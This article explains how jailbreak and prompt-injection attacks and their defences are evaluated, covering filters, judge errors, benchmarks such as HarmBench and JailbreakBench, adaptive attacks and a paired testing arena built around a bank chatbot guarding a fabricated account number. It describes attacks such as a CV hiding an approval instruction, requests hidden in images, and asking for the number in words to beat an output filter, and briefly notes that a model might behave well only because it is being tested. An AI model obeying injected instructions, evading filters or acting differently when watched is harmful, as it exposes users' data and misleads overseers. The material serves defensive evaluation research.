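# Testing attacks and defences for language model safety together on a shared target

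## Attacks, defences, targets and judges

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or for another person's private data, and often put filters around them as well. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking these safety measures to find out how well they work. Some researchers build attacks and others build defences, and both report their results mostly as percentages. Each percentage depends on the attack, the target model, any defence around it, and the judge that decides whether the attack worked.

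For example, testers might place an account number among the records that a bank's customer-service chatbot consults, and instruct the chatbot to keep it confidential. The number is made up, so a leak would harm nobody. One tester then plays a customer and tries to get the chatbot to reveal it. The language model behind the chatbot is the target, the tester's messages are the attack, and a filter that checks incoming or outgoing messages is the defence. A judge, which in most current work is another language model, then reads the transcript and decides whether the number leaked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a testing platform with similar targets, in which the chatbot's document store contains fabricated account numbers, override codes and a hidden system secret.

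### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In the bank example, the attacker is the person typing, who is trying to get around rules set by the developer and the bank. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formalises this idea. The attacker transforms a request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer to that prompt fulfils the original request. The attacker can write the new prompt by hand, use a template, have a second language model revise the prompt after each refusal, or run a search procedure that uses the target's internal signals. The search procedure often needs "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's parameters.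 The bank's customer has only "black-box" access, meaning they can only send text and read the replies.

Prompt injection has a different attacker and usually a different victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and enforces no boundary between them, so it may act on the candidate's line as if the recruiter had written it. At the bank, a customer might upload an invoice in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send the customer's details elsewhere. The customer would be harmed without having broken any rule.

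People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in different ways. NIST calls the stranger's attack "indirect" prompt injection, and keeps "direct" prompt injection for a user whose instructions compete with the developer's. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, objects that they are different. For testing, it is more helpful to use the narrower definitions, in which a jailbreak comes from the user and an injection comes from a third party. The two attacks arrive by different routes, so a filter that checks only what the customer types would miss the line hidden in the invoice.

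### Where defences act

A defence can intervene at several stages between a model's development and the customer seeing its output. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists six, four of which matter most for the bank.

Before any customer uses the model, the developer trains it on examples of requests it should decline, until it refuses to give out confidential numbers. Xu and colleagues point out that this adds little overhead to each conversation, but the developer has to repeat the training for every model and needs full access to its parameters.

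An input filter checks the customer's message and either blocks it or lets it through. Some filters are language models trained to recognise harmful requests. Others measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Strings produced by a search procedure often have very high perplexity. The crudest filters are lists of forbidden phrases, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. NIST notes that filters built on language models are also open to attack, and that their failures may coincide with those of the model they protect.

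Input rewriting alters a message before passing it to the model. The system might surround the message with safety instructions or paraphrase it. Paraphrasing can break an attack that relies on a carefully tuned string of characters, but it can also distort a harmless question.

An output filter checks the chatbot's reply before the customer sees it. To protect the account number, it could simply search for the digits, but this fails if the chatbot writes the number out in words. An output filter has one advantage over an input filter because it can act on what the target disclosed, while an input filter can use only the request.

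The remaining two stages in Luo and Han's scheme are intervening while the model generates its answer and having a second model revise the finished answer. Other schemes group defences differently. Xu and colleagues, for example, treat safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a separate category, whereas Luo and Han count them as input modification.

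### Attack success, defence and over-refusal

In its simplest form, the attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. If the tester tries 100 times and obtains the account number 20 times, the ASR is 20 per cent of attempts. A report of the ASR should include the unit, because a tester who instead measures the share of goals achieved, with ten tries at each, will usually report a higher figure for the same chatbot.

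A round is one exchange, from the attacker's message to the judge's verdict. The defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing for any reason, including rounds in which the filter did nothing and the chatbot declined by itself. The defence rate and the attacker's success rate need not add up to 100 per cent. Under Shen and colleagues' definitions, a round counts towards neither if the chatbot withholds the account number but discloses an override code that the attacker had not asked for.

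The "defence success rate" defined by Xu and colleagues is different from the defence rate. It is the relative fall in ASR when the defence is added, calculated as the ASR without the defence minus the ASR with it, divided by the ASR without it. Suppose the tester succeeds in 40 per cent of rounds against the bare chatbot. With a filter running, the tester succeeds in 10 per cent and gets nothing in the rest. The defence rate is then 90 per cent and the defence success rate is 75 per cent, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the filter.

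Neither number measures whether the chatbot is still useful. A filter that blocks every message has a defence rate of 100 per cent, but it also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A customer who asks where to find the account number on a statement should get an answer, but an overly sensitive filter may block the question because of the words in it. To measure over-refusal, testers send a set of harmless requests and count how many the system refuses. Luo and Han name two public collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, both of which contain harmless prompts close to the boundary of what a model should refuse.

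Counting refusals still does not detect one kind of useless defence. Xu and colleagues mention a trivial defence that always returns safe-looking but uninformative text. It would have a perfect defence rate and no refusals, so detecting it requires a measure of answer quality. Luo and Han use AlpacaEval for this, a benchmark in which a judge model compares the defended system's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. The result is the share of comparisons the defended system wins, corrected for answer length.

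Over-refusal also increases when a developer stacks filters. If either of two filters can reject a message, and each wrongly rejects 5 harmless messages in 100, the pair will reject between 5 and 10, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. NIST therefore recommends evaluating a defence on several qualities at once. If one filter leaks less and another refuses fewer honest customers, which is better depends on how much of each problem the bank can tolerate.

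### The judge and its errors

Calculating any of the rates so far requires knowing which attempts succeeded. People can read the transcripts of small tests, but large tests produce too many. In the first part of their study, Luo and Han ran 19 attacks for 100 harmful goals on six models, with 5 to 80 attempts per goal depending on the type of attack. If every attack used all its attempts, there would be more than 300,000 replies, and a person who spent one minute on each would need over 5,000 hours. Automated attacks also require fast judging. In the setup NIST describes, an attacking model, a target and a judge run together without human intervention, and the judge's verdict on one attempt can guide the next.

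The first automated judges followed simple rules. A typical keyword judge searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none. A chatbot that answers with gibberish has then "leaked" the account number, while one that apologises at length and goes on to give the number has not. Luo and Han report that such judges misjudged often. The question to settle is whether the reply does what the attacker wanted, and that calls for a comparison of meanings, which a language model can attempt and a word list cannot. Xu and colleagues therefore define the judge as a function that takes the target's reply and the original harmful request and returns true or false. They leave the disguised prompt out, since the disguise may have changed the request past recognition. (Their formula for the ASR puts the disguised prompt back in, apparently by oversight.)

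Language-model judges make mistakes too, at rates that vary widely with the judge and the material. The mistakes come in two kinds. A false positive is a reported success that did not happen: the chatbot invents a plausible account number, and the judge scores a leak. A false negative is a real success that the judge misses, for instance because the true number sits in the middle of a long and otherwise evasive reply. Suppose that people reread all 100 of the tester's transcripts and settle what really happened, with these invented counts:

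| | Number really leaked | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports a leak | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge reports no leak | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is 16 of 24, or 67 per cent. Its sensitivity, the share of real successes that it reports, is 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. Its specificity, the share of real failures that it reports as failures, is 72 of 80, or 90 per cent.

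Precision depends on how often attacks succeed as well as on the judge. Suppose the bank installs a better filter, so that only 10 attempts in 100 leak the number, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will report 8 of the 10 real leaks and raise 9 false alarms among the 90 failed attempts, so its precision drops to 8 of 17, or 47 per cent. The filter has halved the true ASR, from 20 to 10 per cent, but the reported ASR has fallen only from 24 to 17 per cent. As the defence improves, the judge's false alarms make up a larger share of the reported successes.

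Single-number summaries of a judge's quality can be misleading. One that Xu and colleagues use is the gap between the ASR according to people and the ASR according to the judge. In the table that gap is 4 percentage points, although the judge got 12 of the 100 transcripts wrong, because missed leaks and false alarms partly cancel. Plain agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. The judge agrees with the human readers on 88 transcripts, but one that always answered "no leak" would agree on 80. Fleiss' kappa, which Xu and colleagues also report, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the table, the chance figure is about 66 per cent and kappa is about 0.65.

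### What a shared target is

An attack and a defence share a target when both are tested on the same model, with the same settings, in the same exchange. The settings include the system prompt, the documents the chatbot can consult, the limit on reply length, and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Luo and Han, for example, fix the temperature at 1 for targets under repeated attack and switch off the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before answering. In a shared exchange, the filter examines the message the tester has just written for this chatbot, and one verdict covers the outcome. A filter scored on a stored list of old prompts and an attack scored on an undefended chatbot have not been tested against each other, even if the chatbot is the same.

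Attack success depends heavily on the target model, as Luo and Han's results without any defence show. With 15 attempts per goal, an attack called Adaptive succeeded on all 100 goals against Vicuna, an openly available model, and on 2 of 100 against Llama 2. The harmful requests with no attack applied succeeded on 83 goals against Vicuna and on 7 against Llama 2. A filter in front of Llama 2 would have almost nothing to stop, and could achieve a high defence rate for that reason alone. The same filter in front of Vicuna would have to stop Adaptive on every goal by itself.

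## Testing attacks and defences separately

Most published scores come from tests in which only one side can change. A researcher with a new attack picks a model, leaves it unchanged, and adjusts the attack to succeed as often as possible. A researcher with a new defence usually collects attacks that other people have written and counts how many still get through. Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, standardised these tests, and researchers still borrow from both in 2026.

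### An attack against a fixed target

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and those papers rarely compared the same methods. The length of reply allowed from the target also differed between papers, and this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30 per cent under the keyword judges then in use.

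In HarmBench, the attack receives a list of harmful goals and produces one or more prompts for each. The target answers every prompt by always choosing the most probable next fragment of text (a "token"), so in principle the same prompt gets the same answer every time. A judge then compares each answer with the goal, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that succeed. Malicious code that doesn't work still counts as a success if it is a clear attempt at the goal, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure the target's safety training separately from its skill.

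The benchmark fixes the goals, the reply length (512 tokens) and the judge. There are 510 goals, 110 of which include an image. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the goals and must keep the other 410 for the final score. For most goals, the judge is a version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. For copyright goals, a program checks whether the reply contains the protected text. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked well against all of the models, though each model did badly against at least one attack.

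Many of the 18 attacks tune their prompts on the same model used to score them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses white-box access to the model to search for a string to add to the request, while PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt. The resulting ASR measures how often an attack succeeds when it can adapt to a target that isn't changed in response.

### A defence against stored attacks

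*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller than HarmBench. It uses 100 harmful goals, four targets (Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and one judge, Llama 3 with a set instruction. The target runs at temperature zero, and its replies stop at 150 tokens by default. HarmBench allows 512 tokens, so ASRs from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, even for the same attack on the same model.

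To test a defence, Chao and colleagues first attack each bare target and save the prompt that the attack produces for each goal. They then put the defence around the same target, send the saved prompts again and judge the new replies. A separate set of 100 harmless requests on matching topics checks for over-refusal, and they flag any defence that leads to refusals of more than 90 per cent of them. Their results for Vicuna, as the percentage of the 100 goals achieved, were:

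| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69 | 55 | 69 | 0 |
| GCG | 80 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| AIM | 90 | 73 | 90 | 1 |
| Prompt with random search | 89 | 68 | 88 | 24 |

AIM is a manually written role-play template, and the last attack combines a template with an automated search. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and bases its result on how the model answers most of them. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and has a safety classifier inspect what remains. The perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, stops nearly all of GCG's strings but none of the AIM prompts, which are ordinary English.

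Chao and colleagues call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation, because the attacker never reacts to the defence. They had hoped for attacks adapted to each defence. They expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next, so they standardised the code for the defences but deliberately left the attacks open.

### How researchers use the two benchmarks in 2026

Most researchers now seem to take only the goals, and sometimes the judge, from either benchmark and build the rest of the test themselves. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of research, includes both goal lists and offers HarmBench's judge as one of 13. The paper notes that new work often relies on purpose-built code instead of existing frameworks. Luo and Han considered both lists and adopted HarmBench's judge after comparing four candidates. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One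 Single Demonstration* (2026) tests a new defence on HarmBench and on AdvBench, an older list of 520 harmful requests, and calls both standard benchmarks.

The stored-attack design is also still in use. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six known jailbreak methods to every request in its goal lists, which include 520 requests from AdvBench and 300 from HarmBench. The AdvBench requests alone produce 3,120 attack prompts, but these come from only six methods, which stay the same whichever defence is tested.

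The choice of goal list affects the score. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, *JailBound* (2026) reports an average ASR of 66.9 per cent with AdvBench, 55.5 per cent with HarmBench and 30.5 per cent with JailbreakBench. A defence paper that reports an ASR without naming the list therefore omits a choice that can double the figure.

The largest recent effort in this style is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026). They sent 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts partly because developers can train a model on public prompts, or optimise it against a public judge, and so raise its score without making it more robust. Secrecy helps with that problem, but the attacks remain fixed,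 and an attacker submits only one prepared prompt, with no chance to respond to a refusal.

### The case for separate tests

These designs persist largely because generating attacks takes so much computing time. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a high-end processor to produce one GCG prompt for a small model. At that rate, 100 goals take roughly 33 hours for a single target. Attacking each of ten defences afresh would mean repeating most of that work ten times, whereas reusing saved prompts requires only 100 short replies per defence.

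Fixed tests are also repeatable. A developer can run the same prompts on every version of a model and notice when an update reintroduces an old vulnerability. If only one component has changed between two runs, it is probably the cause of any difference. Comparisons across many models also depend on keeping the test fixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that, contrary to earlier work, larger models within a family were no more robust than smaller ones. This would have been hard to discover if each model had faced different goals and a different judge.

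A fixed test also measures a real threat, because many people who want to misuse a chatbot will copy a prompt from a website and give up if it fails. If a well-known template gets past a filter on 90 of 100 goals, the bank from the previous section can tell that the filter is inadequate without testing it against a more skilled attacker.

### What separate scores leave out

The bank would also like to know how often a particular attack beats a particular filter around its own chatbot, but it cannot work this out from their separate scores. In the Vicuna results, the perplexity filter removes 96 per cent of GCG's successes, about 1 per cent of the random-search attack's, and none of PAIR's or AIM's. The average relative reduction in ASR is 24 per cent. Applying that average to each attack's undefended ASR would greatly overestimate GCG's success against the filter and underestimate that of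 the other three.

The ranking of the attacks also changes with the defence. GCG is third of the four against bare Vicuna, last against SmoothLLM and second against Erase-and-Check. AIM is first against the bare model but achieves only one goal against Erase-and-Check. Ranking attacks on undefended models is therefore a poor guide to which ones a defender should worry about. Replaying saved prompts shows these differences, but not what the same attack would have found if it had run against the defended model from the start, as it does in a paired test.

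Separate tests also don't measure how well a defence works once the attacker knows about it. Suppose every stored attack makes the chatbot print the account number in digits. An output filter that searches for the digits scores 100 per cent, but a customer who guesses how it works can get around it by asking for the number in words. An attack adjusted to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and older prompts can substitute for it only by luck. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) makes a milder version of this point, that the curated prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench may not keep up with what attackers do in practice. It adds prompts from public online collections, which are more varied but also predate the defence.

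*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The paper warns that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because it followed each defence's original test procedure.

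### The same lesson from image classifiers

This problem had already arisen with programs that recognise images. An attacker can alter a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mislabels it. Many groups proposed defences and reported that standard attacks no longer worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and then Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that attacks adjusted to the defence often still worked. The 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describes one cause. The usual attacks follow a gradient, which indicates how to change the picture to most increase the program's error. Some defences obscured the gradient without eliminating the pictures that fooled the program, so the standard attack failed but a modified one could still find them.

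Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They consider current testing of language-model defences worse than testing of image-classifier defences was a decade ago. Testing is also harder now, because automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people routinely beat them. Against image classifiers, algorithms that needed little compute outperformed people, so a researcher could write a strong adaptive test and run it. An automated attack's failure against a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same failure would have been for an image classifier.

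### Noise at every stage

Even a test that measures the right thing can give unreliable results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined each stage of the usual procedure and argued that accumulated noise can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2026 as a *Position* paper, one that argues for a view.

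Goal lists typically contain 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. If a defence stops attacks on all of 100 goals, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.6 per cent for the true rate at which attacks succeed, and that accounts only for random variation in sampling similar goals. Many papers add to the uncertainty by using a subset, sometimes as few as 40 requests, without explaining how it was chosen. Anyone who wants a comparison must then rerun every older method on the new subset.

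Software differences also add noise. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable settings for things such as conversation formatting and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, and dropped to 47 per cent without a system prompt. In another experiment, mishandling a single invisible space character lowered the ASR by 28 per cent. Researchers also give their attacks different amounts of computing, and often report only the setting at which the new method does best.

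The last stage is generating and judging the replies. In most tests, the target always chooses its most probable next token, but deployed chatbots choose with some randomness and may refuse four times, then give a harmful answer on the fifth try. Attacks that make many attempts also give the judge more chances to report a false success. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25 per cent for particular attacks and up to 24 per cent between models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) have since found that changing the judge or the arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of attacks.

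Based on these findings, Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers use larger goal lists and run them in full, document the software settings, and compare attacks at equal effort or equal success. They also want defence papers to always report over-refusal alongside safety. For judging, they recommend using more than one judge, sampling replies as a deployed chatbot would produce them, and checking perhaps 100 verdicts by hand whenever the attack or defence is new.

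The paper also presents opposing arguments. One is that small lists take few resources, and 50 goals were enough for one group to show convincingly that adaptive attacks break well-known models. This is a good argument for using small lists to expose weaknesses, but much weaker support for a claim of safety, where the confidence interval around zero successful attacks matters. Another objection is that harmfulness has no exact definition, so researchers can keep refining their judges but never perfect them. Beyer and colleagues also consider whether the effort would be better spent on studying models' internals, since a capable model might behave well only because it is being tested.

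Beyer and colleagues' remaining counterargument is that machine learning has often progressed despite bad metrics. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly while researchers criticised its standard metrics. But nobody was trying to defeat the image generators. Defending image classifiers against attack is a closer precedent, and Beyer and colleagues themselves describe that problem as largely unsolved after a decade, partly because of faulty evaluations.

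### What a fixed test can prove

A claim that a defence is robust covers every attack that an adversary with a certain access and budget could mount. A tester runs only a few of those attacks, and the highest ASR among them cannot exceed the highest ASR among all of them. One attack that succeeds often, whether old or new, is enough to refute the claim, but low ASRs on every tested attack do not prove it. This is why Chao and colleagues say that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst case.

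Successful attacks refute a defence's claim only if they are real and not the judge's false positives, so somebody should read the transcripts before reporting that the defence failed. Even then, they refute only the strong claim that the defence protects against every attacker. A perplexity filter that cuts GCG's successes from 80 goals to 3 is useful against people who copy GCG strings, as long as nobody mistakes it for protection against everyone else.

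Low scores are harder to interpret because they have several possible causes. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain harmful requests. Those models may be robust, but they may instead have failed to understand the rewritten requests or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made mistakes.

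Running a live attacker against the defence helps only as far as the attacker is good. A weak attacker adds another low score to *S* and leaves the bound unchanged. Even one strong attacker is not enough, as HarmBench's own experiment with joint development shows. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits the benchmark with letting researchers develop attacks and defences together. Mazeika and colleagues did so once, when they trained a model called R2D2 against a pool of GCG prompts that they kept updating as the model learned.

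GCG succeeded only 5.9 per cent of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B, previously one of the most robust models. Across all the attacks, however, R2D2 came third, behind two versions of Llama 2, and its gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Beyer and colleagues suggest that this is because R2D2 was trained against the particular phrases that GCG and several related attacks try to force at the start of a reply, whereas PAIR depends on those phrases much less. A tester who tried R2D2 and GCG together, with no other attacks, would therefore have overestimated the defence, even though GCG is a strong attack.

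## Scoring a round in which attack and defence share a target

The Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena (ACEA) runs an attack and a defence against each other on one chatbot and scores both sides. It is the platform with the fabricated account numbers mentioned at the start. Shen, Toyoda and Leung built it and described it in a preprint, released in September 2026 before peer review. Their group, Vulcan, has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), a case study of a paid test, describes Vulcan as a security assessment and protection platform from the company AIFT.

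ACEA is a good example because it records what the target would have said even when the defence intervenes. Most tests discard that information, so a tester can't distinguish a filter that stops dangerous attacks from one that stops only attacks the target would have refused anyway.

### The argument for pairing

Shen and colleagues argue that scores are hard to trust when people build and test attacks and defences in isolation. They want to be able to test any attacker against any defender on the same target, with a score for each side and a record of every exchange. The record lets a developer trace a bad result to the message that caused it.

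In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) provide independent evidence that separate runs can mislead. One defence they tested works like SmoothLLM, taking a majority vote over altered copies of a message. They ran an automated attack against Llama 2 without any defence, then ran it afresh against Llama 2 with this one. The attack succeeded on about 15 per cent of attempts against the undefended model and 50 per cent against the defended one, which would suggest that the defence tripled the risk.

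Most of the difference came from the prompts. The attack on the defended model started from the prompts found for the bare model and searched further, which produced prompts that were stronger against both. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested these stronger prompts on both versions, they succeeded 42 per cent of the time against the bare model and 53 per cent against the defended one. With 100 prompts, that gap could be due to chance. On Vicuna, by contrast, separate runs understated the defence's effect. In those runs, attack success was 9 percentage points lower with the defence, falling from 74 to 65 per cent. With the prompts written for the defended model, it fell by 14 points, from 74 to 60.

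A paired test avoids this mistake by judging the defence and the bare target on the same attack. Other work besides ACEA also brings the two sides together. *Adversarial Arena* describes a competition among 10 university teams in which attackers wrote prompts and defenders answered them to produce training data. *MAGIC* trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so both keep changing. ACEA doesn't change any model's parameters, but it gives each side hints about earlier rounds.

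Security Arena, the platform in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), is the most similar to ACEA and also pairs an attacker with a defender for a limited number of rounds. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of battles the attacker wins, whereas ACEA's is the share of rounds. An attacker who gets the bank's account number in two of 20 rounds has an ASR of 10 per cent in ACEA, but the same 20 rounds could count as a single won battle in Security Arena.

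### One round, step by step

Each side connects to ACEA through an adapter, a small program that answers requests over HTTP. A team can write its adapter in any programming language and doesn't have to reveal how its method works. Before a battle, ACEA checks that the attack adapter returns a message and the type of attack. It also checks that the defence adapter returns a decision and a reason, plus a filtered reply if the defence is declared to filter outputs. ACEA rejects a defence that has neither an input filter nor an output filter.

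A round at the bank would then go as follows:

1. The attack adapter writes a message, *a*, that tries to get the account number.
2. The defence adapter allows the message, blocks it, or rewrites it.
3. The chatbot produces one reply, *r*. It answers the original message if the defence allowed or blocked it, and the new version if the defence rewrote it.
4. The output filter, if there is one, passes the reply on or changes it. The text that the customer would finally see is *r′*. After a block at step 2, the customer sees none of the reply.
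5. The judge receives the attack, the reply and the defence's decision, and scores the round.

The judge gives a "raw" harm score to *r*, the chatbot's unfiltered reply, and a "filtered" harm score to what the customer would have seen. The raw score measures the attack's potency. The judge also rates the attack's success and evasiveness, the breach of policy and the quality of the defence, and adds a one-sentence explanation. If the operator has specified in advance what counts as proof of a leak, a match decides the outcome without the judge model.

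Running a blocked attack on the chatbot is useful even though the customer never receives the reply. The reply shows whether the filter stopped a message that would have made the chatbot print the account number, or a clumsy attempt that the chatbot would have refused by itself. The attack's developer can also use these replies to see whether the attack is improving while the filter still blocks every attempt.

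Using one reply for both scores also removes a source of noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts to their defended models a second time, with settings that should make the model always choose the most probable next token, and 6.3 per cent of the replies still differed. The cause was tiny differences in arithmetic when two tokens were almost equally probable. If the bank compared a run with an output filter to a separate run without one, some of the difference would come from this arithmetic rather than from the filter. ACEA avoids this because the judge scores the unfiltered reply and the filter acts on that same reply.

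The undelivered reply is only a hypothetical result. Shen and colleagues warn that it may overstate an attack's risk in a deployed system, where the block would have stopped the attack. It is also a single sample from a chatbot whose replies are partly random, so a message that produced a leak this time might produce a refusal the next. This randomness should roughly average out over many rounds, but the strength of any one blocked attack is uncertain.

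Rewriting causes a bigger problem because when a defence paraphrases the customer's message, the chatbot answers only the paraphrase, and ACEA has no reply to the original. A defence that rewrites every message would have no undefended measurement at all. ACEA could get one by also generating a reply to the original message, but that would require another call to the target in each round. Because the target's randomness isn't fixed, the two replies could also differ for reasons unrelated to the rewriting.

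### Four endings and the rates they produce

The chatbot sometimes reveals confidential material that the attacker didn't ask for, and ACEA counts those rounds separately. Any other round ends in one of four ways:

- The defence lets the message through and the target refuses unaided.
- The defence blocks the message at the input.
- The target gives a harmful reply and the output filter removes it.
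- The attack succeeds.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, also define success against a guarded system as getting past both the filter and the target's own safety training. Let *h* be 1 if the target's unfiltered reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the defence stops the round and 0 otherwise. The attack succeeds when *h* is 1 and *b* is 0, so success is *s* = *h* × (1 − *b*). This formula treats harm as yes-or-no, while ACEA's judge gives a graded score.

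For a battle of *n* rounds, the rates are:

- Attack success rate = (sum of *s*) ÷ *n*
- Defence rate = (rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing) ÷ *n*
- Attributed defence rate = (sum of *b*) ÷ *n*
- Attack potency = (sum of *h*) ÷ *n*

Suppose the bank runs a battle of 20 rounds, with these invented results:

| How the round ended | Rounds | Rounds with a harmful unfiltered reply |
|---|---|---|
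| Target refused unaided | 12 | 0 |
| Defence blocked the message | 5 | 3 |
| Output filter removed the reply | 1 | 1 |
| Attack succeeded | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 6 |

The attacker succeeded in 2 of 20 rounds, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.10. The attacker obtained nothing in the other 18 rounds, so the defence rate is 0.90. The defence itself stopped the attack in only 6 of those 18, 5 at the input and 1 at the output, so its attributed rate is 6 of 20, or 0.30. The potency is also 0.30, because 6 of the 20 attacks produced a harmful reply before any filtering.

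The chatbot itself made two-thirds of the refusals, so the defence rate of 0.90 overstates what the filter did. The attributed rate corrects for that, but it doesn't measure how much harm the defence prevented, because it includes the two blocked messages that the chatbot would have refused anyway. To measure how well the defence handled dangerous attacks, the bank should count only the six potent ones. The defence stopped four of them, or 67 per cent.

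ACEA doesn't report this last ratio, but it can be calculated from ACEA's records. It equals 1 minus the ASR divided by the potency, here 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.30. This is the defence success rate from the first section, except that both numbers now come from the same attacks and the same replies. The ratio is precise only with many potent attacks. With four stopped out of six, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 per cent.

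The attributed rate also favours input filters over output filters. An input filter checks the message before it reaches the chatbot, so it gets credit for blocking attacks that would have failed anyway. An output filter has nothing to remove if the chatbot has already refused. If the bank replaced its defence with an output filter that caught all six harmful replies, the attributed rate would still be 0.30, even though the ASR would drop to zero.

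### Blocks that prevent little harm

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured something similar to the attributed rate, the share of a guarded system's refusals that the filter produced. In the bank's battle this would be 6 of 18, or 33 per cent. WildGuard, the text filter in their main test, replaces the target's answer with a fixed refusal whenever it blocks a message, so they could count its blocks exactly by searching for that text. They used a judge model to count the target's own refusals.

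They kept the filter, the list of harmful requests and the judge the same, and changed only what the filter had to read. Each setting used 100 prompts, on two openly available targets:

| What the filter read | Filter's blocks | Target's own refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
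| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can produce the result in the top row by putting the request in a picture, which a text filter doesn't process. The result in the bottom row can't occur in a deployed system, since the attacker wouldn't send the plain request along with the disguised one. It can occur in a test because benchmark files often store both versions together, and a programmer can easily pass the wrong one to the filter. Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in other released test code. They found code structures that make the mistake easy, but no published scores that were inflated by it.

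A paired test needs the same care. For example, ACEA's attack adapter outputs a label for the type of attack it is using, and passing this label to the defence would give it information that no real attacker supplies.

Zhang and colleagues state that their share measures which component refused, not how much harm the filter prevented. Once the filter blocks a prompt, their system doesn't send it to the target. To measure the filter's benefit, they compared the guarded targets with separate undefended runs. When the filter read the disguised attack as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts but lowered the number of successful attacks by only 9 to 20. Many of the blocked attacks would evidently have failed without the filter.

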